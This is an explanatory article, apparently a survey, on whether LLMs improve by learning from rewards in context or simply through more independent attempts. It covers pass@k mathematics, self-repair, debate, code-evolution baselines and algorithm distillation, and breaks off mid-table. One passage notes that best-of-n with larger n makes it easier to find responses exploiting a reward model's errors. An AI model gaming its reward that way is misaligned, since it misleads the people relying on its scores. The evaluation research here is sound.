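# In-context learning from reward compared with repeated independent sampling

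## Independent attempts and attempts that learn from reward

Repeated independent sampling and in-context learning from reward are two ways to get a better answer from a large language model after training. Repeated independent sampling means asking the model the same question many times, each time from scratch, and keeping the best answer. In-context learning from reward means asking once, scoring the answer, and asking again with the earlier answers and their scores in the prompt. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it writes. Both are forms of test-time compute, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines as extra computation used after training to answer a specific query.

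In the Game of 24, for example, the player gets four numbers and must use each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, to reach 24. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave puzzles of this kind to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which wrote out three arithmetic steps and a final answer on each try. With independent sampling, GPT-4.1 might receive the puzzle 4, 9, 10 and 13 twenty times, and a program would check the answers for one that makes 24.

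In the sequential version, a second copy of GPT-4.1 rates every step by whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24 (3 for surely, 1 for likely, 0 for impossible), and the rated attempts go into the next prompt. Song and colleagues show one such history for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. One attempt starts well with 10 − 4 = 6, but then computes 13 − 6 = 7, which leaves 7 and 9. These can't make 24, and the attempt ends at 63. Another adds all four numbers to get 36 and is rated 0 at every step. The latest attempt computes 9 + 10 = 19 and 19 − 13 = 6, both rated 3, but then adds the remaining 4 and 6 instead of multiplying them. With that history in the prompt, the model only has to correct the last operation, whereas an independent attempt has to find the whole solution again.

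Researchers disagree about which method does better for the same computation, and about whether rising scores along a sequence mean that the model has learned something or has only searched among answers it could have produced anyway. They have given three answers. The first is that scores rise because the model gets more attempts, so the same number of fresh attempts would do as well or better, as *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports for small code-writing models asked to repair their own failed programs. The second, which Song and colleagues defend partly with their Game of 24 results, is that the model learns from the rewards in its prompt much as a reinforcement learning algorithm would. The third is that the history only helps the model pick out a way of answering that it had already learned in training.

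### Policy, reward and feedback

These positions are hard to tell apart without fixed terms. A policy is the probability distribution over responses that a model gives for a particular prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write it as π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. They borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent improves by acting and collecting rewards, and treat the prompt as the agent's state and the response as its action.

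A frozen model is one whose weights do not change during the task. Its policy depends on the prompt as well as the weights, so the policy can differ between the first attempt and the tenth if the prompt has changed in between. Everyone in the dispute accepts this, but they disagree about how to interpret the change in policy.

An attempt is one complete response or, in an interactive task, one full episode. A reward is a number that scores an attempt, either as pass or fail or on a graded scale. It may come from a program that checks the answer, the environment, a separate model trained to predict human judgments, or the model itself, scoring its own attempt. Feedback is anything the model receives about an attempt, including rewards, test outputs, observations and written critiques. In one episode of ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments that Song and colleagues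 also used, the task was to change the state of water. The agent earned 3 points for going to the bathroom, 66 for focusing on the water there and 2 for switching on the kitchen stove, a total of 71 out of 100. The message that the stove was now on and the 2 points are both feedback, but only the points are a reward.

The distinction matters in practice because many experiments give the model several kinds of feedback at once and then credit the reward. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tests such feedback separately on small, frozen code models. It compares blind resampling with showing the model its failing program, the facts observed on running it, or both. Every condition may generate the same amount of text. This is a matched budget, meaning that the methods being compared may spend the same amount in a stated unit, such as attempts, tokens (the word fragments that models read and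 write) or money. The unit must be stated because methods matched in one unit may differ in another. A prompt that grows with every attempt uses more input tokens each time, so *Falsification, Not Exposure* claims a match only for the output.

### The two procedures

Independent sampling draws every attempt from the same prompt, with no sight of earlier attempts. The attempts differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, to a degree that the operator controls with a setting called temperature. Best-of-n is independent sampling of n attempts followed by a choice. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the model draws y₁, …, yₙ from π(· | x), and the procedure returns

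y* = argmax r(x, yᵢ) over i = 1, …, n,

where r is the reward and argmax picks out the attempt with the highest one.

The sequential method is a loop. Stripped of the details that vary from paper to paper, it runs like this:

1. Start with a description of the task and an empty history.
2. Give the model the task and the history, and let it make one attempt.
3. Score the attempt.
4. Append the attempt and its score to the history.
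5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out or an attempt passes.

The first attempt therefore comes from π(· | x), and attempt t comes from π(· | x, y₁, r₁, …, yₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁). Song and colleagues keep as much of the history as fits in the model's context window (the longest prompt it can take). They also add an instruction to the prompt, asking for either a response unlike all the earlier ones or one that will score higher. One version of their method alternates between these instructions, and another lets the model choose.

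Both methods use the reward. Best-of-n uses it once, at the end, to choose an attempt. The loop can do the same, but it also puts the reward into the prompt, where it can shape the next attempt. A gain over a single unaided attempt therefore doesn't show that the model learned from its scores, since selection alone could produce it. In the history for 4, 9, 10 and 13, none of the three attempts makes 24. Best-of-n with these scores would return the highest-scoring failure, the one that ends at 10, and make no use of the information that its first two steps were sound. The loop could use that information in its next attempt.

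### The chance of at least one success

How much should one expect from independent attempts alone? Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and since the attempts are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Let E be the average number of independent attempts needed to get a success when each attempt succeeds with probability p. The first attempt is always needed, and with probability 1 − p it fails, after which E more attempts are needed on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

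If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the first success takes 20 attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. With p = 0.001, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, and 20 attempts give a chance of about 2%. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that the formula requires independent attempts and an oracle, a perfect checker that recognises any correct attempt. It also notes that repeated sampling helps most when p is neither tiny nor already close to one.

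The formula does not hold for the loop. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, who use it to forecast success over thousands of attempts, say outright that it leaves out methods that depend on history, such as self-reflection and the repair of code from execution feedback. But a version of it survives. Let pₜ be the chance that attempt t succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. The loop then succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability

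1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ).

If the history has no effect, every pₜ equals p and the loop is best-of-n with a longer prompt. If p is 0.001 and ten failures teach the model enough to raise its chance to 0.05 for the next ten attempts, the twenty attempts succeed with probability 41%, against 2% for independent ones. The history can also hurt. If p is 0.05 and seeing one failed attempt cuts the chance to 0.01 for every later attempt, twenty attempts in a loop succeed with probability 22%, against 64% for independent ones. Most experiments on the subject in effect test whether the history raises or lowers pₜ.

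### Why the average over many problems flattens

Researchers usually report results for a whole benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, where the curve has a different shape. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the starting point for most later papers, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem from models of that time on mathematics and programming tasks. They measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, which much of the literature calls pass@k, for k attempts. Coverage kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. But every model in the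 Pythia family stayed at zero on those programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

Coverage rose slowly, though, often by roughly equal amounts each time the number of attempts grew tenfold, whereas the formula for a single problem implies that the chance of failure falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that failure does fall exponentially on each individual problem. Coverage rises slowly because it averages over problems of very different difficulty. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, and after that nearly all further progress comes from problems where p is tiny. The table shows the effect on an invented benchmark in which half the problems have p = 0.05 and half have p = 0.001.

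| Chance of at least one success | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem with p = 0.05 | 5.0% | 64.2% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| Problem with p = 0.001 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| Average over the benchmark | 2.6% | 33.1% | 54.5% | 59.1% |
| Formula applied to the average p | 2.6% | 40.3% | 92.4% | 99.4% |

The bottom row shows the mistake of putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this always gives an upper bound on real coverage, and that the bound is exact only if all problems are equally hard. They also show that halving the failure rate on one problem takes a fixed number of additional attempts, while halving it on a benchmark with many very hard problems requires multiplying the total number of attempts by a fixed factor. Kazdan and colleagues estimate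 the spread of difficulty from a small sample and spend most of their sampling budget on the hardest problems. Their method predicts coverage at large k better than earlier methods that fitted a line to the early part of the curve.

The flattening is just as visible with current models. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of agents that build visual software, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 37.9% of the game-building tasks on its first attempt, 58.6% within two attempts and 62.1% within three. If every task had the same 37.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, three attempts would have solved about 76%. Of the 18 tasks the model solved, it solved ten on all three attempts and eight on only one or two. The percentages imply a sample of only 29 tasks, so the exact shape of the curve means little.

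In *CurveShift* (2026), an older group of models solved 3.8% of hard test items per attempt and only 7.0% within ten attempts, whereas a simulation with independent attempts had predicted 19.6%. *CurveShift* attributes this to strongly correlated attempts and systematic failures. Bay and Yearick show that such a correlation can arise from differences in difficulty between problems. They used a log in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems, in five separate sessions, and found almost no dependence between attempts at a given problem once its difficulty is fixed. Pooled over the whole benchmark, the correlation was 0.40, nearly all of it because some problems were much harder than others.

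A falling success rate among the problems still unsolved therefore doesn't show that the history is hurting the loop. The rate would also fall with independent sampling, as the easy problems drop out. The loop has to be compared with independent attempts on the same problems, with the same n.

### Which score counts

Curves for the same loop can look opposite if one paper plots the best-so-far score and another plots the last-attempt score. The best-so-far score is the highest score up to that point, and the last-attempt score is the score of the most recent attempt. In the ScienceWorld history, the episode that earned 71 points was followed by one that earned 69, so the last-attempt score fell by two while the best-so-far score stayed at 71.

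A best-so-far score can never fall, and it rises even for a model that ignores its history, because more attempts give more chances. A rising best-so-far curve is therefore informative only next to the best-of-n curve for the same budget. The last-attempt score is flat apart from noise under independent sampling, so if the last-attempt score climbs in a loop where the model sees its earlier attempts and rewards, the policy has changed. Song and colleagues publish both curves. Their last-attempt curve on the Game of 24 swings up and down because every other prompt asks the model for something completely different from what it has tried before, so low scores on those attempts are expected. Which score matters in practice depends on whether the user can discard bad attempts, which is possible when looking for a proof but not when an agent has already sent emails.

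Coverage also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. This is nearly true when there is a test suite or proof checker, but otherwise a selection method has to choose an attempt, and its accuracy can be far lower than coverage. Brown and colleagues found that on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a correct answer somewhere among its attempts for 82.9% of problems at 100 attempts and 98.44% at 10,000. When they used majority voting or a reward model to choose the answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

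Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because it returns the model's most common answer, and a larger sample only makes it more certain which answer that is. If that answer is wrong, further attempts push the vote's accuracy on the problem towards zero, even as the chance that at least one attempt is correct keeps rising. In their log of 500 mathematics problems, 88% had a correct answer among the 256 attempts, but the vote picked the correct one for only 45%. The gap also appears in more recent settings, though its size varies a good deal. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), a research agent called SLEUTH scored 61.3% with a single run, 64.7% by voting over eight runs, and 70.0% if any correct run among the eight counted. In *ScaleDiag* (2026), models had to find the right point on a screen to click. Always choosing the best of eight samples would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 points, while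 the rule actually used, which takes the most central of the eight points, changed it by between −1.4 and +0.3 points.

Selecting by reward can do better than voting if the reward is good. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger n also makes it easier to find a response that exploits the reward model's errors. Test suites can be unreliable too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. A faulty reward can make best-of-n choose the wrong response at the end, and in a loop the error also goes into the next prompt.

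## The case that extra attempts explain the gains

Suppose a model solves each problem in a set with probability 0.3, and its success rate rises to 80% over five attempts in which it sees its earlier answers and their scores. Five independent attempts with a perfect checker would have solved about 83% of the problems, so the rise alone is not strong evidence of learning.

Splitting the gain into two parts avoids this mistake. Let L(k) be the success rate of the loop after k attempts, and I(k) the success rate of k independent attempts. The gain over a single attempt is

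L(k) − I(1) = [I(k) − I(1)] + [L(k) − I(k)].

The first bracket is the effect of more attempts (+53 points in the example), and the second is the effect of the history (−3 points). A loop that retries k times deserves credit only for the second bracket, which is what it achieves beyond k uninformed retries.

People who think extra attempts explain the gains claim that the second bracket is usually small and sometimes negative. They add that most reports of self-improvement can't show otherwise, because they compare the loop with a single attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* reports that evaluations of self-repair almost always use a baseline that never retries, and its placebo-controlled study favours blind resampling. (Self-repair means giving a model its failed program and the test output, and asking for a correction.) For small frozen code models, *Falsification, Not Exposure* identifies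 fresh sampling within the same output budget as the real competitor to repair. On this view, an attempt that sees the history is worth no more than another independent one, which needs no special prompt and can run in parallel with the others.

### Repairing code

Two papers from 2023 did much to bring this control into research on language models. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had a model write several initial programs for a task and ran each one against the task's unit tests, which check a program's output on given inputs. If none passed, the model received each failing program with its error message, explained the fault and wrote a corrected version. Olausson and colleagues counted every program produced, so n initial programs with m repairs of each made a total of n + nm. They divided the pass rate of self-repair by the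 pass rate of the same number of independent programs from the same model. A ratio above 1 means self-repair had the higher pass rate.

The ratios stayed close to 1. On 300 programming challenges from the APPS benchmark, GPT-4's ratio was 1.05 when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, and 0.97 when it wrote two and repaired each ten times. Its best setting beat independent sampling by 8%. GPT-3.5 gained marginally, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs. On HumanEval, a set of easier Python tasks, the gains reached 10% for Code Llama, a small open model from Meta, and 3% for GPT-3.5, which was already close to the maximum score. Counting tokens instead of programs gave the same overall trends.

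Olausson and colleagues explain why the benefit of self-repair is hard to predict. Repairs and independent attempts both succeed more often on easier tasks, and either effect can be larger. They also found that using more of the budget on initial programs consistently helped, because a larger set is more likely to include one that is nearly right. Using it on more repairs of the same program mostly did not help. The best version of self-repair was therefore mostly independent sampling, followed by one round of repair.

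Gains were larger than average on the hardest APPS problems, those from programming competitions, where self-repair improved GPT-3.5's pass rate by up to 34% relative to independent sampling. When a stronger model, GPT-4, explained the faults, the weaker model's repairs beat its own independent samples at every budget. However, a user who can use GPT-4 to explain a bug could also use it to write the program.

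In a further experiment, 16 programmers wrote two explanations for each of 40 failing GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% with its own. On competition problems the rates were 14.7% and 3.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The near-tie with independent sampling was therefore measured on models that had to diagnose their own mistakes and often did so incorrectly.

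### Self-correction and debate

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined methods in which a model reviews its own answer, or several copies criticise one another, without outside information. One is multi-agent debate, from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The debate paper acknowledges that the extra computation is a limitation, and that debates typically ended in agreement, sometimes on a wrong answer that the models confidently affirmed.

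Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original prompts, three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. They used all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, instead of the original 100. Their control was self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over independent responses and so needs no reward.

| Responses generated | Majority vote over independent responses | Multi-agent debate |
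|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

A single response scored 76.7%, so debate improves on one attempt. Debate also scored slightly higher than a vote over three responses, the control in the original paper. But three copies that debate for two rounds produce nine responses, and a vote over nine independent responses scored five points higher than debate. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is a kind of vote in which the models combine the answers less accurately than a simple count does.

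Huang and colleagues found two other ways an unfair control can create an apparent gain. One came from earlier studies, which had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep their answers, two rounds of revision lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. Stopping at the first correct answer prevents the model from replacing it with a wrong one, while wrong answers get another attempt. Best-of-n has the same advantage when it has a perfect checker, so a fair comparison would give the checker to both methods. They did not run this comparison, and they considered the checker unrealistic for reasoning problems, where a user who already had the answer would not need the model. In programming, though, a test suite often provides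 a checker.

The other problem was the initial prompt. In one earlier study, the model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly state this requirement, but the feedback prompt asked the model to find the missing words, and coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, a single response covered 81.8% of the words, and adding the self-correction steps lowered coverage to 75.1%. The independent attempts therefore need the same task description as the loop, because otherwise gains from better instructions are attributed to the loop.

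### Results with later models

The case that extra attempts explain the gains has weakened somewhat for code. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) repeated Olausson and colleagues' comparison on HumanEval with four models from 2024 and 2025. It compared self-repair, in which a model gets up to five sequential attempts with error messages, with five independent samples. Self-repair matched or beat independent sampling for the three stronger models and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens across all four. The paper attributes this to better models making better use of error messages.

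However, two features of the design favour the loop. The sequential attempts used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, while the independent samples used a temperature of 0.8, so the two methods differed before the model received any feedback. The loop also stopped as soon as a program passed. If independent sampling always drew all five samples, some of the token savings came from stopping early, which independent sampling can also do with the same tests.

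Newer evidence on debate agrees with Huang and colleagues' findings. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) ran ten copies of Qwen3-8B-think, a small reasoning model, for three rounds. It compared debate with isolated self-correction, in which each copy revises its own answer without reading the others. Self-correction left accuracy at 73.6%, the same as in the first round. Debate slightly lowered coverage across the ten copies, from 75% to 73% on one test set and from 93% to 91% on another. On GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, debate used 22,346 tokens per problem, compared with 12,461 for self-correction and 1,811 for a single response.

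### Code evolution and two simple baselines

Code evolution is a more elaborate form of the loop. A system starts with a program, asks a language model for improved versions, scores them automatically and stores them in an archive. It builds later prompts from archived programs, usually chosen for a mix of high scores and variety. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved several mathematical bounds this way, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is a similar open-source system. One test problem for both is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. The model writes a program that outputs the centres and radii, and a checker confirms that no circles overlap and adds up the radii. The sum is the reward, and the archive serves as the history.

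Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked how much of this machinery matters. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, and a developer of ShinkaEvolve helped with the runs, so the comparison doesn't come from a rival. They tested two baselines:

- Independent random sampling is best-of-n, with up to 2,000 programs per mathematical problem.
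- Sequential conditioned sampling draws a first generation of 20 programs in the same way. For each new program it then adds to the prompt three programs picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation. After ten generations it starts again from scratch.

Neither baseline selects programs by score during the search. But on the mathematical problems, the sequential baseline includes the scores of the three chosen programs in the prompt, so it is a limited form of in-context learning from reward. Only the other baseline tests whether independent attempts are enough.

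The comparison covered four domains, each with its own kind of budget. The table gives the number of problems on which each baseline matched or beat the specialised system.

| Domain | Budget | Specialised system | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds (9 problems) | $20 of model calls per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Heuristics for hard optimisation problems (10) | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
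| Machine learning competitions (10) | 24 hours on one graphics processor | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Agent scaffolds for competition mathematics | 50 scored designs for independent sampling | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | No clear difference from ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |

A scaffold is a program that makes a series of model calls to solve a problem. All the search methods chose scaffolds that did worse on new questions than a hand-written one that asks the same question several times and takes a vote. Each scaffold's score came from only 90 attempts at questions, so the searches tended to select lucky scaffolds over good ones. Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times and estimated a 0.49 probability that ShinkaEvolve's would beat the one from independent sampling. When they scored the most promising candidates again on a larger sample, independent sampling found a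 better scaffold, about as good as a vote over ten answers.

These results are strong evidence against complicated selection rules, but weaker evidence that seeing earlier programs doesn't help. On the nine mathematical problems, sequential conditioned sampling did better than independent sampling on four, worse on two and equally well on three. Its average rank on those problems was 1.8, compared with 1.9 for ShinkaEvolve and 2.3 for independent sampling, where lower is better. It also did better than independent sampling in seven of the ten machine learning competitions. The differences are often small, and ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost, but the results suggest that seeing earlier programs sometimes helps, even when they aren't selected by score.

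The competitions also show that feedback can be necessary. Programs written in one go almost never ran, often because the task description left out details of the data. Gideoni and colleagues therefore let both baselines debug each program until it worked. The attempts were independent in that a new one didn't see the previous ones, but each included its own loop of error messages and corrections. The researchers conclude that textual feedback matters in this domain, unlike in the mathematical problems and scaffold design.

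#### The kissing problem

The sequential baseline was designed with problems like the kissing problem in mind. In eleven dimensions, the goal is to find the largest number of spheres that can all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. A model's first answers usually list the spheres' positions directly instead of extending constructions mathematicians already know, so one would expect building on earlier programs to help.

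With a $20 budget, both baselines found arrangements of 438 spheres, while ShinkaEvolve's iterative search found 402. AlphaEvolve had reached 593, one more than the previous record, with an unknown but probably much larger budget and more expert knowledge. Because the budget, the knowledge and the search method all differ, it is unclear which of them caused the 155-sphere gap between AlphaEvolve and the baselines. Iterative search could still plausibly help on this problem, but the experiment showed no advantage at $20.

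#### Prompts and problem formulations

Some of a search method's apparent merit comes from choices people make before the search starts. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes hints on circle packing, but in only one of three runs with a prompt containing little expert knowledge. The same hints made both baselines perform worse than they did without hints, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to prevent its particular errors. A fair control therefore needs more than identical prompts, since a prompt tuned for one method can handicap another.

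How people formulated a problem mattered even more. One problem concerns a constant that limits how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be concentrated, and a lower score is better. AlphaEvolve had lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. When every method can reach the best score a formulation allows, the methods will tie whether or not feedback helps them search.

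Gideoni and colleagues think their results probably hold for much larger budgets. They note that their own budgets were at least as large as usual, and that Tsoukalas and colleagues later found a very simple evolutionary system competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But that system still evolved its programs, so its success is evidence for simple methods and doesn't show how well independent sampling does at that budget.

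### Replies from builders of evolutionary systems

Developers of evolutionary systems have continued to report gains at matched budgets. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ask the model for up to seven programs in one response and change that number as the search stalls or progresses. Their paper doesn't cite Gideoni and colleagues, but it offers evidence on the same question. They ran TurboEvolve until it had tested 800 programs, or 100 for tasks of speeding up code on graphics processors, and averaged the cost of the model calls over five runs. They let each competing system spend the same amount. Across eight tasks and two Gemini models, TurboEvolve had the best result in 15 of 16 combinations.

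The budgets were well matched, but the competing systems, OpenEvolve, LoongFlow and PartEvo, are all evolutionary, and none of them draws independent programs from the task description alone. An additional control, Independent-K, replaces each request for K programs with K separate requests for one program. The K programs are independent of one another, but they still depend on the earlier search, because each request contains a parent program and other examples from an archive that changes after every group.

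Independent-K is still a useful control for the narrower question of whether batching helps. On the concentration problem, with about 798 programs each, TurboEvolve reached a mean score of 0.331 and Independent-K reached 0.347, where lower is better. Asking for several different programs at once therefore seems to produce better candidates than asking for them separately, at least on this one task with one model. The missing control is to request the same batches using only the task description. It would be a strong competitor because it would share TurboEvolve's savings from batching without needing a prompt full of earlier programs.

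*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) provides better evidence for evolution. It searches for small programs that control how a mobile network divides its capacity among groups of users, and compares evolution with prompting alone. Both methods use the same model (Claude Haiku 4.5), shared task prompt and final selection rule, with 64 proposed programs per run and ten runs per method. Evolution from scratch draws 16 initial programs and then makes twelve rounds of four changes. Its best score kept improving as it used more of the budget, while prompting alone gained little after the first draws. *TurboEvolve* lacks this comparison. However, the evidence concerns a single application, and an equal number of proposals doesn't mean an equal number of tokens.

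The control is also beginning to appear in benchmark designs. *k-server-bench* (2026) asks systems for mathematical functions that might help prove an open conjecture about online algorithms. It tests ShinkaEvolve and LoongFlow alongside best-of-n, which is included to measure the gains from more sampling without refinement.

### Ties at a single budget

The result of even a perfectly matched control applies only to the budget the researcher tested. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research ran three evolutionary strategies on five common optimisation tasks, varying the number of separate searches and the number of iterations in each. The best way to divide a fixed budget between more searches and longer ones depended on the strategy, the task and the total budget, and so did the ranking of the strategies. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with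 one search was the best with forty. On another, the best number of iterations was well below the usual one, so using the budget for more searches instead of the extra iterations would have raised the score.

A comparison between in-context learning from reward and independent sampling can mislead. Suppose, hypothetically, that each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability 0.02. The in-context loop succeeds with probability 0.01 on each of its first 20 attempts, but the failures it has collected raise that to 0.05 on every later attempt.

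| Chance of at least one success | 20 attempts | 26 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 33% | 41% | 64% |
| Loop | 18% | 40% | 82% |

A researcher who stopped at 20 attempts would conclude that the history hurts performance, and one who stopped at 26 would report a tie. Both would miss that the loop had learned something useful. Conversely, a loop may gain quickly by fixing small errors and then stay close to one flawed solution while independent sampling catches up.

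Many claims of self-improvement therefore fail because extra attempts could explain the gains. But a tie or a win against independent sampling at one budget doesn't show whether feedback helps at other budgets. Finding out requires measuring both methods' success rates over a range of budgets, with enough runs to tell a real tie from noise.

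## The case that models learn from reward in context

If a model learns from reward in context, its attempts should improve as rewards accumulate. The improvement should shrink when researchers remove the rewards, and it should also appear on tasks the model wasn't trained on. A higher score than best-of-n at one budget isn't enough to show that a model learns this way. The clearest example of such learning comes from a network that wasn't a language model and was trained specifically for it.

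### Algorithm distillation

A reinforcement learning algorithm normally improves an agent by changing the weights of its network. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, showed that a network can also improve with fixed weights if it has been trained on examples of learning. An ordinary policy gives probabilities for the next action from the current observation o. Laskin and colleagues call a policy an algorithm if it also takes in a long history h of earlier observations, actions and rewards, so that it gives P(a | h, o). If the history spans several episodes, such a policy can act differently in the tenth episode than in the first. Their method has three steps:

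1. Train a separate reinforcement learning agent on each of many tasks, and save everything it sees, does and earns, from its first clumsy episodes to its last.
2. Train one transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each agent's next action from the saved history before it.
3. Freeze the transformer, put it in a new task with an empty history, and let its own actions and rewards fill the context.

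In step 2, training minimises the sum of −log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ) over the recorded steps, which penalises the transformer for giving a low probability to the action the agent took. Because the recorded agents improve over time, accurate prediction requires working out how good the agent is now and what a slightly better one would do.

One test environment, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent knows only its own position, earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the goal, and returns to the centre after 20 steps. It has to find the goal by exploring, then use that reward in later episodes. In a harder environment, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 combinations of key and door positions, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The frozen transformer's return per episode rose in these environments and in a three-dimensional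 maze that it saw only as images. Return per episode is a last-attempt score, so extra attempts can't explain the rise.

The most useful control was a second transformer with the same design, trained only on recordings of expert agents, which showed good behaviour but no improvement over time. In most environments it failed to explore or improve. Laskin and colleagues also started both transformers with a history from a half-trained agent in Dark Room. The expert-trained one played at roughly the same level as the agent in its prompt, while the other improved until it was nearly optimal. The history had to cover two to four episodes for this to work well.

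In another experiment, the transformer chose among ten slot-machine arms over 100 pulls. The rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. The transformer still did nearly as well as the standard algorithm it had imitated. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that such a network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm and hasn't just memorised its training tasks. But the rewards were sometimes under even-numbered arms in training, so the test situation was rare but not new. The result is therefore also consistent with the rival explanation that the history only selects among behaviours the network already had.

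### Language models without this training

As far as is publicly known, nobody trained GPT-4.1 to imitate the learning histories of other agents. Much of the text language models learn from is finished work, which resembles the expert recordings more than the learning histories. Some of the text shows progress, such as forum threads in which people fix a program over several tries. Whether that is enough to teach a model to improve from rewards is an empirical question. Song and colleagues hypothesize that a pretrained language model already has this ability and that a suitable prompt can bring it out.

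Theory supports the weaker claim that attention can implement learning from reward. In *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that a simple attention model with one linear layer can imitate a policy-improvement algorithm on linear bandits. In a linear bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards, and each option's expected reward is a linear function of its features. The proof assumes enough pretraining with a special objective, and doesn't show that ordinary pretraining produces this ability.

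Experiments on bandits are discouraging for the stronger claim. Song and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found language models uncompetitive with standard bandit algorithms, even when researchers added summary statistics to the prompt or filtered out bad choices. If pretraining had given these models a general reinforcement learning algorithm, one would expect it to work best on bandits, which are about the simplest problems such algorithms solve. Song and colleagues respond by moving to tasks that need knowledge of mathematics, science and language, where they think language models have the advantage. This is a reasonable choice for building a useful method, but it makes the source of any gain harder to identify, because the model already knows a great deal that is relevant to each task.

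### What Song and colleagues put in the prompt

They call their method ICRL prompting (for in-context reinforcement learning). The preset version alternates between asking the model for something new (exploration) and asking for a higher reward (exploitation), and the autonomous version lets the model choose. The program doesn't select or reorder attempts by reward, drop failures, vary the temperature or add written criticism. Song and colleagues kept the method this simple so that they could credit any improvement to the model rather than to the surrounding code.

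They call their evidence a "duck test". If a process maximises reward, balances exploration against exploitation, improves with a longer history, and gets worse with a short history or no reward, they conclude that it is probably reinforcement learning. The International Conference on Learning Representations accepted the paper for 2026, and a January 2026 revision added mathematics competitions, more models and two tests of the mechanism.

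The comparisons with independent sampling all use large numbers of attempts:

| Task | Model | Where the reward comes from | Loop | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1's own ratings of each step | 90% solved (preset), 84% (autonomous) | 49% solved |
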